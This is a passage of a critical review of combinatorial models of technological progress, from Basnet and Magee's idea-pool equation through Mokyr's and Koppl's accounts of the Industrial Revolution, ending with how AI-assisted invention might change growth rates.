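Two steps in this argument are weak. Basnet and Magee have no evidence that the design variable changes by 1 per cent whenever the number of successful ideas rises by 1 per cent. They also treat $N_S$ as a count that grows as $N^{1/d}$, but McNerney and colleagues derived that growth for performance, not for the number of successes. In their model, each success cuts cost by a roughly constant percentage and takes longer to find than the last, so the number of successes rises only with the logarithm of attempts. The equation makes more sense if $N_S$ is an index of how far engineers have improved the means of changing $s$. For example, better ways of printing circuits let chipmakers shrink transistors, and the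 smaller transistors raise performance by more than the printing improved.

In the original model, McNerney and colleagues found an exponent of $1/(\gamma d)$, where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Basnet and Magee leave out $\gamma$, in effect setting it to 1 everywhere. Using an average $d$ can also be misleading, because if some components are much more entangled than others, the slowest-improving one eventually limits how fast the whole device improves.

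### Furnaces, engines and chips

In a blast furnace, for example, capacity depends on volume, which is proportional to $s^3$, while cost depends mainly on surface area, which is proportional to $s^2$. Capacity per unit of cost is therefore proportional to $s$, so $A = 1$. Basnet and Magee check this against an empirical finding that doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by 60 per cent. Capacity per unit of cost then rises by a factor of $2/1.6 = 1.25$, while $s$ rises by a factor of $2^{1/3} = 1.26$, so $A$ is very close to 1.

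Halving the width of a transistor on a computer chip doubles its switching speed and lets four times as many fit in the same area. Computations per second per unit of volume are therefore proportional to $s^{-3}$, so $A = 3$. $A$ could approach 4 if the chip's layers also become thinner.

The combustion engine is less straightforward. Basnet and Magee assume that its power rises with its volume but that it loses heat through its surface, so power is $as^3 - bs^2$. Power per unit of volume is then $a - b/s$. They write that this rises roughly in proportion to size when heat loss is small, but their equation implies the opposite. If $h = b/(as)$ is the share of power lost as heat, then

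$$A = \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

An engine that loses half its power this way has $A = 1$. One that loses a tenth has $A = 0.11$, because it has so little heat to save that making it bigger barely helps.

Basnet and Magee offer chips and engines as preliminary support for the scaling part of their model. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and Basnet and Magee estimate that the scaling factor $A$ is three or four times as large for chips as for engines. If the ratio is three, interactions must account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. But if engines lose 30 per cent of their power as heat, their $A$ is 0.43 and scaling alone explains the sevenfold difference. These two domains cannot test the claim, because $d$ has not been measured for either and $A$ is uncertain for engines. Basnet and Magee say that a proper test would need reliable scaling factors for at least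 ten domains.

### How wide a range the equation allows

Basnet and Magee think $d$ might plausibly range from 1 to 6. The table shows the resulting improvement rates for their example value of $K = 0.118$.

| Scaling factor | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = 1$ | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| $A = 3$ | 35% | 18% | 6% |
| $A = 4$ | 47% | 24% | 8% |

The model's highest rate is 24 times its lowest, slightly more than the 22-fold range in the data. But even the highest rate is below the 65 per cent observed in the fastest domain. Reaching 65 per cent with $A = 4$ would require $K$ to be at least 0.16, even if a change to one component never affected another.

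The shortfall does not refute the model, because Basnet and Magee chose the values behind $K$ for convenience and never calibrated it. The model therefore cannot predict the rate of any particular domain, but it can predict how two domains compare, because $K$ cancels:

$$\frac{K_1}{K_2} = \frac{A_1}{A_2}\cdot\frac{d_2}{d_1}.$$

Comparisons between domains don't show where the exponential growth comes from, because the ratios would be the same if attempts to improve devices grew exponentially for a reason unrelated to combining ideas.

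### Do fewer interactions mean faster progress?

The best direct test of the equation concerns $d$. Engineers can map the interactions in a device by interviewing its designers, but such a map was available for only one domain with a known improvement rate. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, used patent wording instead. They read 60 patents from five domains to find words that signal unwanted side effects or conflicts between parts, and chose six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They then counted these words in about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 domains. They left out genome sequencing because chemical formulas distorted the word count.

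Domains whose patents used these keywords less often tended to improve faster. The improvement rate was positively correlated with the inverse of the keyword count ($r = 0.56$, $p = 0.002$), and the correlation remained positive in 20 random selections of 14 domains, ranging from 0.41 to 0.81. The inverse keyword count accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in rates. Scaling and errors in measuring both quantities may explain some of the rest.

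The link has a plausible physical explanation. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that handle a lot of power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips, which handle information at very low power. Engineers must match components to one another to transfer power efficiently, while chip designers deliberately mismatch them so that one does not disturb the next. Heat and other side effects also grow with power.

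It is less certain that the keywords measure $d$. Aircraft had the highest count, as one might expect, but MRI and CT scanners were among the lowest. Scanners are complicated machines, though the model depends on how far each change spreads, not on the number of parts. The keyword counts may also reflect how long a field has been accumulating known faults, or how its patent lawyers describe older devices. A positive correlation also does not establish that the rate is proportional to $1/d$, since many other decreasing relationships would produce one too.

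### Effort within a domain

If every domain can use every idea, a domain should not need a large research effort of its own to improve quickly. Benson and Magee tested this by comparing improvement rates with the number of US patents in each of the 28 domains from 1976 to 2013. Patent counts ranged from 154 to almost 150,000. The correlation was 0.33 ($p = 0.085$), which was not statistically significant.

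Basnet and Magee describe this as no correlation, which is too strong. With 28 domains, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.63, which includes the correlation of 0.56 that they found for interactions. Benson and Magee are more careful and allow that patent counts may be a poor measure of effort.

They compare science and inventions from every field to a rising sea that lifts all domains, though how much each domain benefits depends on its nature. In their data, about 90 per cent of the patents cited by a domain's patents come from outside that domain, which fits this picture. But domains that drew more on outside knowledge did not improve noticeably faster, and neither did those that cited more science.

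Even a true correlation of zero would not show that a domain's own effort is unimportant. Under McNerney and colleagues' equation, the improvement rate depends on how fast attempts grow, not on how many there are. If two domains have the same $d$ and their own attempts both grow by 5 per cent a year, they improve at the same rate, even if one makes a hundred times as many attempts as the other. A fairer test would compare improvement with the growth of effort in each domain.

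The strongest predictor in Benson and Magee's data was how often other patents cited a domain's patents within three years ($r = 0.76$). Such measures can help estimate rates where performance data are missing. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides data for a later method, which estimates a domain's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Magee, 2020) applies the method to domains that cover 97 per cent of US patents. The estimates range from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 per cent for network management software.

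A 120-fold range would be hard to fit into the equation if $A$ stops at 4 and $d$ at 6. The fastest domains are mostly software, and their design variable is not obvious. However, the top estimate is far above the 65 per cent that Basnet and Magee give as the highest measured rate, so it may be an artefact of extending the method too far. The estimates also depended little on the number of patents in a domain. This agrees with the earlier result on effort but adds little independent support, because the rates are estimated from patents rather than measured performance.

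### Noise and technologies that do not improve

The model also predicts that the year-to-year noise in a domain's progress is proportional to its improvement rate. Basnet and Magee attribute all the randomness to the creation of ideas, and $A_J/d_J$ multiplies that randomness just as it multiplies growth. They think *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) appears to confirm this prediction.

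Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies, many of them chemicals, and found that costs which fell faster also fluctuated more. A straight line fits the relationship well ($R^2 = 0.87$). However, a power-law fit gave an exponent of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.06, whereas strict proportionality requires an exponent of 1. Doubling the improvement rate thus raised the fluctuations by about 65 per cent instead of 100. Farmer and Lafond suggest that fast progress may amplify fluctuations, as in the model, but also that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return.

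The size of the noise is a bigger problem for Basnet and Magee's explanation. Under their rules, $N/2$ attempts that each succeed with probability $P$ give a yearly growth rate whose standard deviation, as a share of the rate itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-P)}{PN}}.$$

With $P = 0.25$ and a million ideas, this is about a quarter of 1 per cent. In Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit, the noise is more than three quarters of the improvement rate. Chance could produce that much noise only in a pool of about ten ideas. If chance were the source, all domains would also have good and bad years together, because they share the pool. The fluctuations must therefore come mostly from somewhere else, such as the prices of materials or the difficulty of fitting ideas into particular devices. McNerney and colleagues' simulations show that this difficulty can cause large fluctuations. When one component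 limits a device, cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant decline. The 13 included crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity. After inflation, coal has shown no long-term price trend in 150 years, and the cost of nuclear power has doubled or tripled. Solar modules, by contrast, became more than 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. In the model, a technology can't get worse, because engineers reject any change that lowers performance. Fuel prices and safety rules can raise costs without making a design worse, so these cases don't directly contradict the model. But they show that exponential improvement looks more universal than it is when researchers study only the technologies that improve.

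### Steady progress takes ever more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2017), co-written by Charles Jones, who proposed the recipes model, defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the number of people working to improve it. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. Research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and it declined in more than 85 per cent of the firms sampled. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth has not sped up.

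This looks like bad news for a model in which the success probability never falls. In fact the model implies it. The pool grows by a fraction $P/2$ in each step, and that takes $N/2$ attempts, so growth per attempt is

$$\frac{P/2}{N/2} = \frac{P}{N}.$$

In Basnet and Magee's main example, five attempts expand a pool of ten ideas by 12.5 per cent, or 2.5 percentage points per attempt. When the pool has 694 ideas, the same 12.5 per cent takes 347 attempts, or 0.036 points per attempt. Growth per attempt has fallen almost 70-fold, although one attempt in four still succeeds. The model counts each success as one new idea, whereas Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them gives a constant percentage growth rate. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

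Even in the model, ideas for improving an individual device become harder to find. The chance that one more idea improves the device is proportional to $C^d$, and since performance rises as $N^{1/d}$, that chance falls as $1/N$. When the pool of ideas has doubled, engineers must try twice as many ideas for each improvement. But they also get twice as many new ideas a year, so the number of improvements a year stays constant, and each one raises performance by a similar percentage.

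Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the standard. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers as the first did. On this view, each researcher adds far more transistors to a chip than before. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but the percentage growth rate would still be expected to fall if the number of researchers stopped growing, as it does in Basnet and Magee's model when the number of attempts stays fixed.

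The same figures allow a rough check on $K$. The number of transistors that fit in a given area is proportional to $s^{-2}$, so $A = 2$. Since $d$ cannot be less than 1, growth of 35 per cent a year requires $K$ to be at least 0.175. Under the attempt rule, the number of attempts must grow at the same rate. But Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew by only 4.3 per cent a year in the US economy and by about 6.8 per cent in chips. The equation can hold only if each researcher made over 10 per cent more attempts every year, perhaps with the help of computers, or if transistor size responds more strongly to new ideas than Basnet and Magee assume. Nobody has measured either, but this is a stricter test of the model than comparing domains, where $K$ cancels out.

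### Other ways to get an exponential trend

An exponential trend in performance is weak evidence for combination, because simpler processes produce it too. In many industries, cost falls by a fixed percentage, typically 20 per cent, each time the total number of units ever made doubles. This is called Wright's law, after the engineer who found it in aircraft production in 1936. If total production doubles every three years, cost then falls by 20 per cent every three years, which is an exponential trend. McNerney and colleagues designed their model to explain Wright's law, and it includes no pool of ideas or transfer between fields.

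The two explanations are hard to separate with ordinary data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that total production to date is a running sum, which smooths out fluctuations in yearly output. If output grows at a fairly steady rate, the sum very closely follows an exponential curve over time, and forecasts based on production nearly match forecasts based on time. They differ most in industries where the growth of total production fluctuates widely. Farmer and Lafond report that the two methods forecast about equally well in an earlier comparison.

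The steady versions of Weitzman's and Charles Jones's models also give exponential growth, as does the early phase of the two-scale TAP equation. So performance trends are better at ruling out models whose growth rate changes quickly. Benson and Magee report that many of their fastest domains had kept up their pace for more than 35 years and that none had slowed appreciably. If the pool had been close to its ceiling or to an explosion, all these rates should have changed together. But Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less.

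Basnet and Magee's model is distinctive because every domain depends on the same pool. If $K$ halved, perhaps because inventive effort around the world grew more slowly, every domain's improvement rate should also halve, whether or not people were buying more of its products. Under Wright's law, only domains whose own production grew more slowly should improve more slowly. Wars and sudden subsidies could help distinguish the two, because they can change an industry's production for reasons unrelated to how fast its technology is improving.

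## The historical record of the shift from slow to sustained progress

Patent counts and performance trends mostly cover the period after technological progress had become steady. To find out how it became steady, historians have to study the eighteenth century and earlier, for which they have few direct measures of technology and rely mainly on income estimates.

### Slow growth, faded bursts and steady growth

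In Britain and Sweden, income per person rose and fell between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries but hardly grew overall. Over the past 200 years, it has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year in both countries, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of that year's economics prize. At that rate, income doubles every 47 years and rises about 20-fold in two centuries. The earlier period also produced inventions, including the printing press, but they did not lead to lasting growth.

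World estimates show a similar change. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) puts yearly output per person at between 450 and 700 dollars (in 1990 prices) before the Industrial Revolution, about 870 dollars in 1870 and more than 7,600 dollars in 2008.

Economies grew before 1800. The economic historian Joel Mokyr points out in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005) that Western Europe was much richer in 1700 than in 1066. But earlier growth usually came from better trade, credit and law, stayed within small areas such as a successful city state, and often attracted greedy neighbours. Spain lost its early sixteenth-century prosperity within about a hundred years, and Venice and the Dutch Republic had lost theirs by 1800.

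The early figures are rough, because historians reconstruct them from scattered records of wages, prices and harvests. If income in 1300 was only half the current estimate, growth over the next four centuries was about 0.17 percentage points a year faster than it appears, enough to turn stagnation into slow growth. But to hide growth of 1.5 per cent a year, the estimate for 1300 would have to be almost 400 times too high, so the contrast with the modern period is secure.

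Direct measures of early technology are even less certain. Paradiso's *A reconstruction of the time series of global technology* extends data Lilley published in 1948 into a series that starts in 5000 BC, and finds that it follows a path similar to that of income per person. Lists of this kind probably miss many early inventions, which would make early progress look slower than it was.

### Mokyr's account of the change

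Mokyr received half of the 2025 economics prize for identifying what sustained growth requires. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model in which new products displace old ones. Mokyr distinguishes propositional knowledge, about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, about how to make things work. Basnet and Magee's categories of Understanding and Operations follow this division.

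In Mokyr's view, the two kinds of knowledge developed largely separately for most of history. Craftsmen knew that a method worked but not why, so they had little basis for choosing which changes to try. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results. Scientists' knowledge became more useful to craftsmen, whose work in turn gave scientists new facts to explain.

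In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, the economic historian Koschnick (2025) draws on the work of Terry Reynolds to describe how theory and experiment improved the waterwheel. Eighteenth-century mathematicians tried to calculate how much power a wheel could draw from a stream. Their predictions were usually wrong, but engineers such as John Smeaton used them to decide what to test. The engineers found better designs by building and measuring working models, and their measurements helped correct the theory. Traditional wheels captured 30 to 40 per cent of the water's energy, while the improved designs captured 60 to 80 per cent.

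Inventors improved the waterwheel by using theory to guide their search, without having to discover a new natural effect. In Basnet and Magee's terms, this raises the success probability $P$ rather than adding a basic idea.

Mokyr thinks sustained growth also needed people who could turn designs into working products, and Britain had many skilled artisans and engineers. It also needed a society that tolerated change, because new technology threatens those who profit from the old. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the British Parliament as an example of an institution where competing interests could reach a compromise instead of blocking change. Knowing why something works can weaken resistance to it. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died if staff washed their hands, and he might have persuaded his colleagues sooner if he could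 have explained the result.

Mokyr attributes these changes to the "Industrial Enlightenment", a growing belief that people could and should use knowledge of nature to make production more efficient. He traces this belief to the philosopher Francis Bacon.

### Testing the feedback with old book titles

Koschnick was the first to test Mokyr's feedback quantitatively. English books of the period had titles of about 55 words that summarised their contents, so he could compare the wording of almost 286,000 titles from 1600 to 1800, along with short patent descriptions. He classed 6,266 of these texts as theoretical (physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias) and 4,784 as technical (trades, navigation, scientific instruments and patents).

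Koschnick used a language model trained mainly on historical texts to measure how similar the titles were. He counted a title as innovative if it resembled its field's titles from the next 20 years more than it resembled earlier ones. He counted a technical title as borrowing from theory if it was closer to recent theoretical titles than similar earlier technical titles had been. For example, a book on pumps that discussed air pressure would borrow more than earlier books on pumps that did not. He then asked whether titles that borrowed more were also more innovative than others from the same field and year.

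The table shows how much more innovative a title was, on average, if it borrowed twice as much.

| Period | Technical titles that borrowed from theory | Theoretical titles that borrowed from technology |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1720 | Less innovative | No clear difference |
| 1720–1739 | Changing from less to more | No clear difference |
| 1740–1759 | 8.8% more | 9.5% more |
| 1760–1779 | 10.6% more | 8.3% more |

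Early theory may have held technology back because it was often wrong. The belief that nature abhors a vacuum, for instance, implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but real pumps failed above about ten metres. Some early applications, such as a burning glass for melting metal, worked but cost too much.

For patents alone, borrowing from theory made no clear difference until 1760–1779, when patents that borrowed twice as much were 9.4 per cent more innovative. The timing fits Mokyr's account well, since the benefit appeared first among books and then among patents, decades before incomes began to grow steadily.

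Koschnick's measures are very noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, the correlation between the innovation score and the number of later references to the patent was only 0.02. Random noise usually hides a relationship, but both of Koschnick's measures depend on the wording of the same title, which could create a false one. If writing about machines in scientific language came into fashion, an early follower would seem both to borrow from science and to be innovative, even if the author had learned nothing from science.

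To check for this, Koschnick repeated the analysis with borrowing from 45 other groups of titles, such as poetry and law. For 1760–1779, none had as large an effect in either direction ($p = 0.022$, the lowest value this test can give). The main results also held after a language model had rewritten every title in a simpler style. Neither check rules out a fashion confined to science and technology. However, patents that borrowed more from theory after 1760 also received more later references, which is better evidence against such a fashion. The benefit to theoretical titles in 1760–1779 was no longer statistically significant when he counted borrowing from patents as well as from books.

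The titles also offer some support for Mokyr's emphasis on open exchange. Between 1740 and 1779, technical works by fellows of the Royal Society borrowed 8.7 per cent more from theory than other technical works did, and those by members of the Society of Arts, founded to promote useful knowledge, borrowed 13 per cent more. Works by engineers did not borrow more in this period. We can infer little about artisans from this, since many of them never published anything.

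Koschnick stresses that these results are associations. They show that borrowing had begun to accompany innovation in both directions, as a feedback loop requires, but they do not measure how fast knowledge grew or whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain growth.

They do bear on a weakness in Basnet and Magee's explanation, which is that halting growth becomes steady only with an outside change, such as more useful science. Koschnick provides independent evidence of such a change, though the change looks more like a rise in $P$ than a faster supply of basic ideas.

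### Inventions that owed little to science

Many of the best-known inventions of the period needed no new science. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the 1760s, for example, was a hand-driven wooden frame that spun several threads at once. Cotton was the leading industry of the Industrial Revolution, yet Koschnick finds no significant benefit for textile patents from borrowing theory. The benefit was strongest in engines, metallurgy, mining, glass, pottery, food and ships.

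Mokyr accepts that most of the important early inventions owed little directly to science and that most advances in physics and chemistry came too late to influence them. He also cites the historian John Harris, who blamed France's backwardness in steelmaking partly on its reliance on scientists, whose advice was at first wrong and later useless.

Mokyr replies that the main thing to explain is why progress sped up in the nineteenth century instead of fading, not why the first inventions appeared. Earlier societies also had clusters of inventions, and without better knowledge of nature this cluster would have run into diminishing returns too. Those diminishing returns resemble the ceiling in Basnet and Magee's model, where inventors with no new basic ideas eventually run out of combinations.

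Mokyr also defines propositional knowledge much more broadly than science, including catalogues of facts that nobody could yet explain, such as the right temperature for a vessel or the best fertiliser for a soil. People of the period measured and tabulated the properties of materials from iron to molasses long before they understood them. This breadth makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a table of correct temperatures is also a set of instructions. Even supporters disagree about which knowledge is propositional. Mokyr includes the shortest sailing routes, while Koschnick counts books on navigation as prescriptive.

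Mokyr notes that the historians Nathan Rosenberg and Derek de Solla Price thought technology had influenced science more than the reverse. He suggests that science and technology both depended on other causes, including the Enlightenment. If so, part of the link in Koschnick's data may come from those shared causes rather than from feedback.

### A take-off that was bound to come

Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues argue that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause. Their model is a version of the TAP equation, in which groups of existing things yield new ones. People modify single goods or combine up to four of them, with the same chances of success throughout history. New goods appear very slowly at first, but each one adds to the possible combinations, so an explosion eventually follows "with probability one". They consider it "largely accidental" that the explosion came in England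 in the late eighteenth century.

Koppl and colleagues argue that bad institutions only delay the explosion. They retell a Roman story of an artisan who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. When the emperor learned that nobody else knew the secret, he had the man killed for fear that the glass would make gold worthless. Seizures and killings lower the chance of success, they argue, but with enough time even a very low chance is sufficient.

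On this account, incomes stayed flat for so long because population grew whenever output did. Only the explosion made output grow faster than population could.

To compare the model with world output from AD 1 to 2015, they use the formula

$$Y = M K^{1/3} L^{2/3},$$

where $Y$ is output, $M$ the number of kinds of goods, $K$ capital and $L$ population. People save a quarter of output, and the model starts in AD 1 with 50 or 88 kinds of goods. The calculated curves follow the historical estimates reasonably well.

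The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koppl and colleagues take population from historical estimates instead of deriving it from the model. Since AD 1, world population has grown about 43-fold and output per person 11- to 17-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population therefore accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the growth in total output that the model must match.

The published settings also seem to contain an error. Under them, each group of $i$ goods has a yearly chance of about $0.0006/(6i)^2$ of producing a new good. Fifty goods would then yield 0.28 new ones in the first year, and the number of goods would explode after about 60 years, around AD 60. The chance would have to be some 30 times lower to delay the explosion until about the present.

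*Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) tests a combinatorial model on 2,000 years of world output and on US patents filed from 1835 to 2010. It reports that the model explains the pace of technological change, the pattern of patent citations and the growing complexity of tools. However, explaining the pattern of citations is different from explaining the total number of US patents, which has not grown explosively.

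ProSocial World (2025) compares the TAP equation with rough estimates of the number of tools people have had. By these estimates, people took millions of years to go from about a dozen tools to a few hundred, hundreds of thousands of years to reach a few thousand, and only thousands of years to reach millions. This pattern fits the equation, but ProSocial World acknowledges that nobody knows the true numbers.

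These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the output model. If capital keeps pace with output, income per person in the formula rises as $M^{3/2}$, so an 11- to 17-fold rise in income requires only five to seven times as many kinds of goods. Starting from 50 kinds in AD 1, the world would now have about 250 to 330. $M$ can therefore only be an index of technology, which makes it hard to say what a combination of four of its units represents.

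### Was the explosion really inevitable?

The explosion is certain in this model because the number of goods never falls. If goods can disappear, a small stock of them may shrink to nothing before the explosion happens. Societies do lose techniques when the people who know them die or a trade collapses. Institutions that cause such losses could prevent an explosion, not merely delay it.

The steady growth that followed the Industrial Revolution is a bigger problem for the 2018 model. In the model, groups of four soon supply most new goods, so the percentage growth rate of $M$ rises roughly with $M^3$. Since income per person rises with $M^{3/2}$, each doubling of income should roughly quadruple its growth rate. Yet income in Britain and Sweden has doubled more than four times in 200 years at a roughly constant rate. World growth did speed up as more countries industrialised, but countries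 can grow faster by adopting existing technology, without any increase in invention. To fit this record, the model needs something that restrains growth soon after the take-off, such as rising research costs.

Felin and Singell object that the model leaves out how people choose what to combine. In its equation, the chance of success depends on how many things people combine, not on which ones. The 2023 book says that "progress comes from tinkering, not thinkering", but also notes that the Wright brothers did not try to combine locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds. What Mokyr calls propositional knowledge could help guide the choice.

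The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the success rate changed. Koppl and Kauffman hold that a constant rate is enough to explain the shift, while Mokyr's account implies that the rate rose in the eighteenth century. Steel and colleagues, who include Kauffman, acknowledge that output could have followed the same curve without a combinatorial explosion, either through population growth or through a process in which each good gives rise to new ones at a rate that increased over 100 to 200 years.

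### Coal, wages, institutions and population

Other explanations concern people's reasons for inventing, or the number of people able to invent. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that labour was expensive and coal cheap in Britain, so machines that burned coal to save labour became profitable there first. E. A. Wrigley stresses coal itself, which gave Britain far more energy than its woodland could. Early steam engines support both arguments, because they wasted so much fuel that most were economical only at coal mines.

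These accounts explain Britain's lead better than Mokyr's or Koppl's does. In Basnet and Magee's terms, prices affect how many attempts people make and which problems they work on. But a strong reason to save labour does not guarantee that anyone can invent a machine that does so. Mokyr argues that explanations such as coal, the 1688 revolution that strengthened Parliament, and the empire all depend on technological change but do not explain why it continued. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for a purely British cause, since several Western economies industrialised. Koschnick regards the explanations based on prices and resources as complementary to Mokyr's.

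Population could drive growth without any change in prices or science. If more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people, population and technology speed up each other's growth. The economist Michael Kremer developed this argument in 1993. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) uses an "extremely simple" model of this kind to account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world economic and population growth. Its data run from AD 1 to 1973, but world population growth began to slow around 1970, so the fit covers almost none of the period in which the pattern of accelerating growth broke down.

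A curve that is flat for centuries and then rises steeply contains little information beyond when it turns and how steeply it rises. A model with a few adjustable numbers can usually match both, so a close fit cannot show which explanation is right.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Comparing places is more informative than tracing one curve of progress for the whole world. *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, in Engelsberg Ideas, notes that China had gunpowder, printing and the compass before Europe. China also had a larger population than any European country, but it did not industrialise first. Mokyr argues that Europe industrialised first because its political divisions encouraged competition while its scholars shared ideas across borders. The reviewer finds this part of his theory less satisfactory.

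Koppl and colleagues mention another explanation, which is that Chinese officials' power to seize property discouraged people from putting inventions to use. If that is why China did not take off first, the place and date of the Industrial Revolution depended on institutions after all. Their model could still correctly predict that a take-off would happen somewhere eventually, but that claim is much weaker and can hardly be tested against the historical record.

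Earlier bursts of invention could show whether societies ran out of ideas. Mokyr's 2002 book, as Koschnick summarises it, describes waves of invention that soon faded, including mechanical clocks in the late Middle Ages and cast iron in the fifteenth century. If inventors had used up the available combinations, improvements should have become rarer while the craft still prospered and its techniques were still in use. If war or seizure ended the burst, invention should have stopped abruptly when the disruption came. The decline of Venice is less useful because growth like Venice's had come more from trade and institutions than from technology.

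In Britain, borrowing between theory and technology began to accompany innovation before income grew steadily, which favours Mokyr's account. But the same order of events would also fit an account in which growing technical knowledge improved science, and cheap coal or high wages then determined when industry took off. Koschnick's titles cannot distinguish between these accounts, because his measure of innovation needs 20 years of later titles and so ends in 1779, before most of the acceleration.

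A comparison with France would be a stronger test, because France shared in the Enlightenment and had leading scientists but industrialised later. If French technical works began to benefit from theory in the same decades as British ones, the feedback was not enough, and something else, such as coal, wages or skilled artisans, must explain Britain's lead. If French works began to benefit later, Mokyr's explanation would gain support. Researchers would need the full texts of French books, because long summary titles were peculiar to England.

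## What AI systems that combine ideas change in the model

AI systems now do some of the work of inventing, so researchers can study any change in the pace of progress as it happens. In Basnet and Magee's model, AI could change the number of attempts per step, the success probability $P$ or the supply of basic ideas. It could also change two things the model leaves out: the distance between the ideas that inventors combine and the number of candidates they can test.

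### Ten times as many attempts

Suppose AI lets inventors make ten times as many attempts per step, while $P$ stays at 0.25. Basnet and Magee do not discuss this case, but it follows from their growth formula:

$$K = \ln\left(1 + 10\times\frac{0.25}{2}\right) = \ln 2.25 = 0.81.$$

The pool then grows by 125 per cent per step instead of 12.5 per cent. Starting with ten basic ideas, it reaches its maximum of 1,023 ideas in about 6 steps instead of 39. After that, it can grow only when scientists discover another basic idea.

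A simulation would take somewhat longer, because growth slows as the pool fills. The first step would also have 50 attempts but only 45 different pairs, so inventors would have to repeat some pairs.

The table compares this change with others. The third column assumes that no basic ideas arrive on the way to the ceiling. The last column uses the earlier estimate that scientific understanding grows at a rate of 0.09 a year and assumes that this understanding must triple to yield a basic idea.

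| Change | Growth rate $K$ below the ceiling | Steps from 10 ideas to 1,023 | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 39 | 0.057 |
| $P$ doubles to 0.5 | 0.223 | 21 | 0.057 |
| Every attempt succeeds | 0.405 | 11 | 0.057 |
| Ten times the attempts | 0.811 | 6 | 0.057 |
| Understanding grows twice as fast | 0.118 | 39 | 0.114 |

Better searching leaves the long-run rate unchanged because inventors then wait longer at each ceiling. If understanding had to grow by only half to yield a basic idea, ten times as many attempts would raise the long-run rate from 0.118 to about 0.15, far less than the sevenfold rise in $K$.

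Real inventors are probably far from their ceiling, so extra attempts could be valuable for some time. But faster searching would shorten that time. In the model, with 30 basic ideas, the pool would reach its ceiling in 21 steps instead of 148.

It also matters whether AI makes more attempts at once or makes each one faster, because attempts in the same step cannot build on one another's results. Making ten times as many attempts in one step multiplies the pool by 2.25, whereas taking ten ordinary steps in the same time would multiply it by 3.25. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that, in research generally, extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them simultaneously and recombine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds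 up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI considers this implausible for very large numbers of researchers, but still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

### The slowest part of an attempt

Inventors have to think of a combination, build it and test it, and AI may speed up only some of these steps. If thinking takes two days of a ten-day attempt, an AI that does it instantly lets inventors make 25 per cent more attempts, which raises $K$ from 0.118 to only 0.145. In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model of research, AI's effect likewise depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

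Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks slow growth. Their disagreement depends partly on whether a lot of output from one task can make up for a shortage in another. Suppose production needs two equally important tasks. AI performs one and produces $x$ units, while people perform the other and produce one unit. If the tasks can substitute for each other fairly well, total output might be

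$$Y = \sqrt{x}.$$

If each task is a "weak link" that limits the whole, total output might instead be

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x + 1}.$$

Both formulas give 1 when $x$ is 1. When AI produces 100 units, the first gives 10 and the second gives 1.98. Under the second formula, output never exceeds 2, however good AI becomes.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Basnet and Magee left out the second loop, which runs from ideas through income to research effort.

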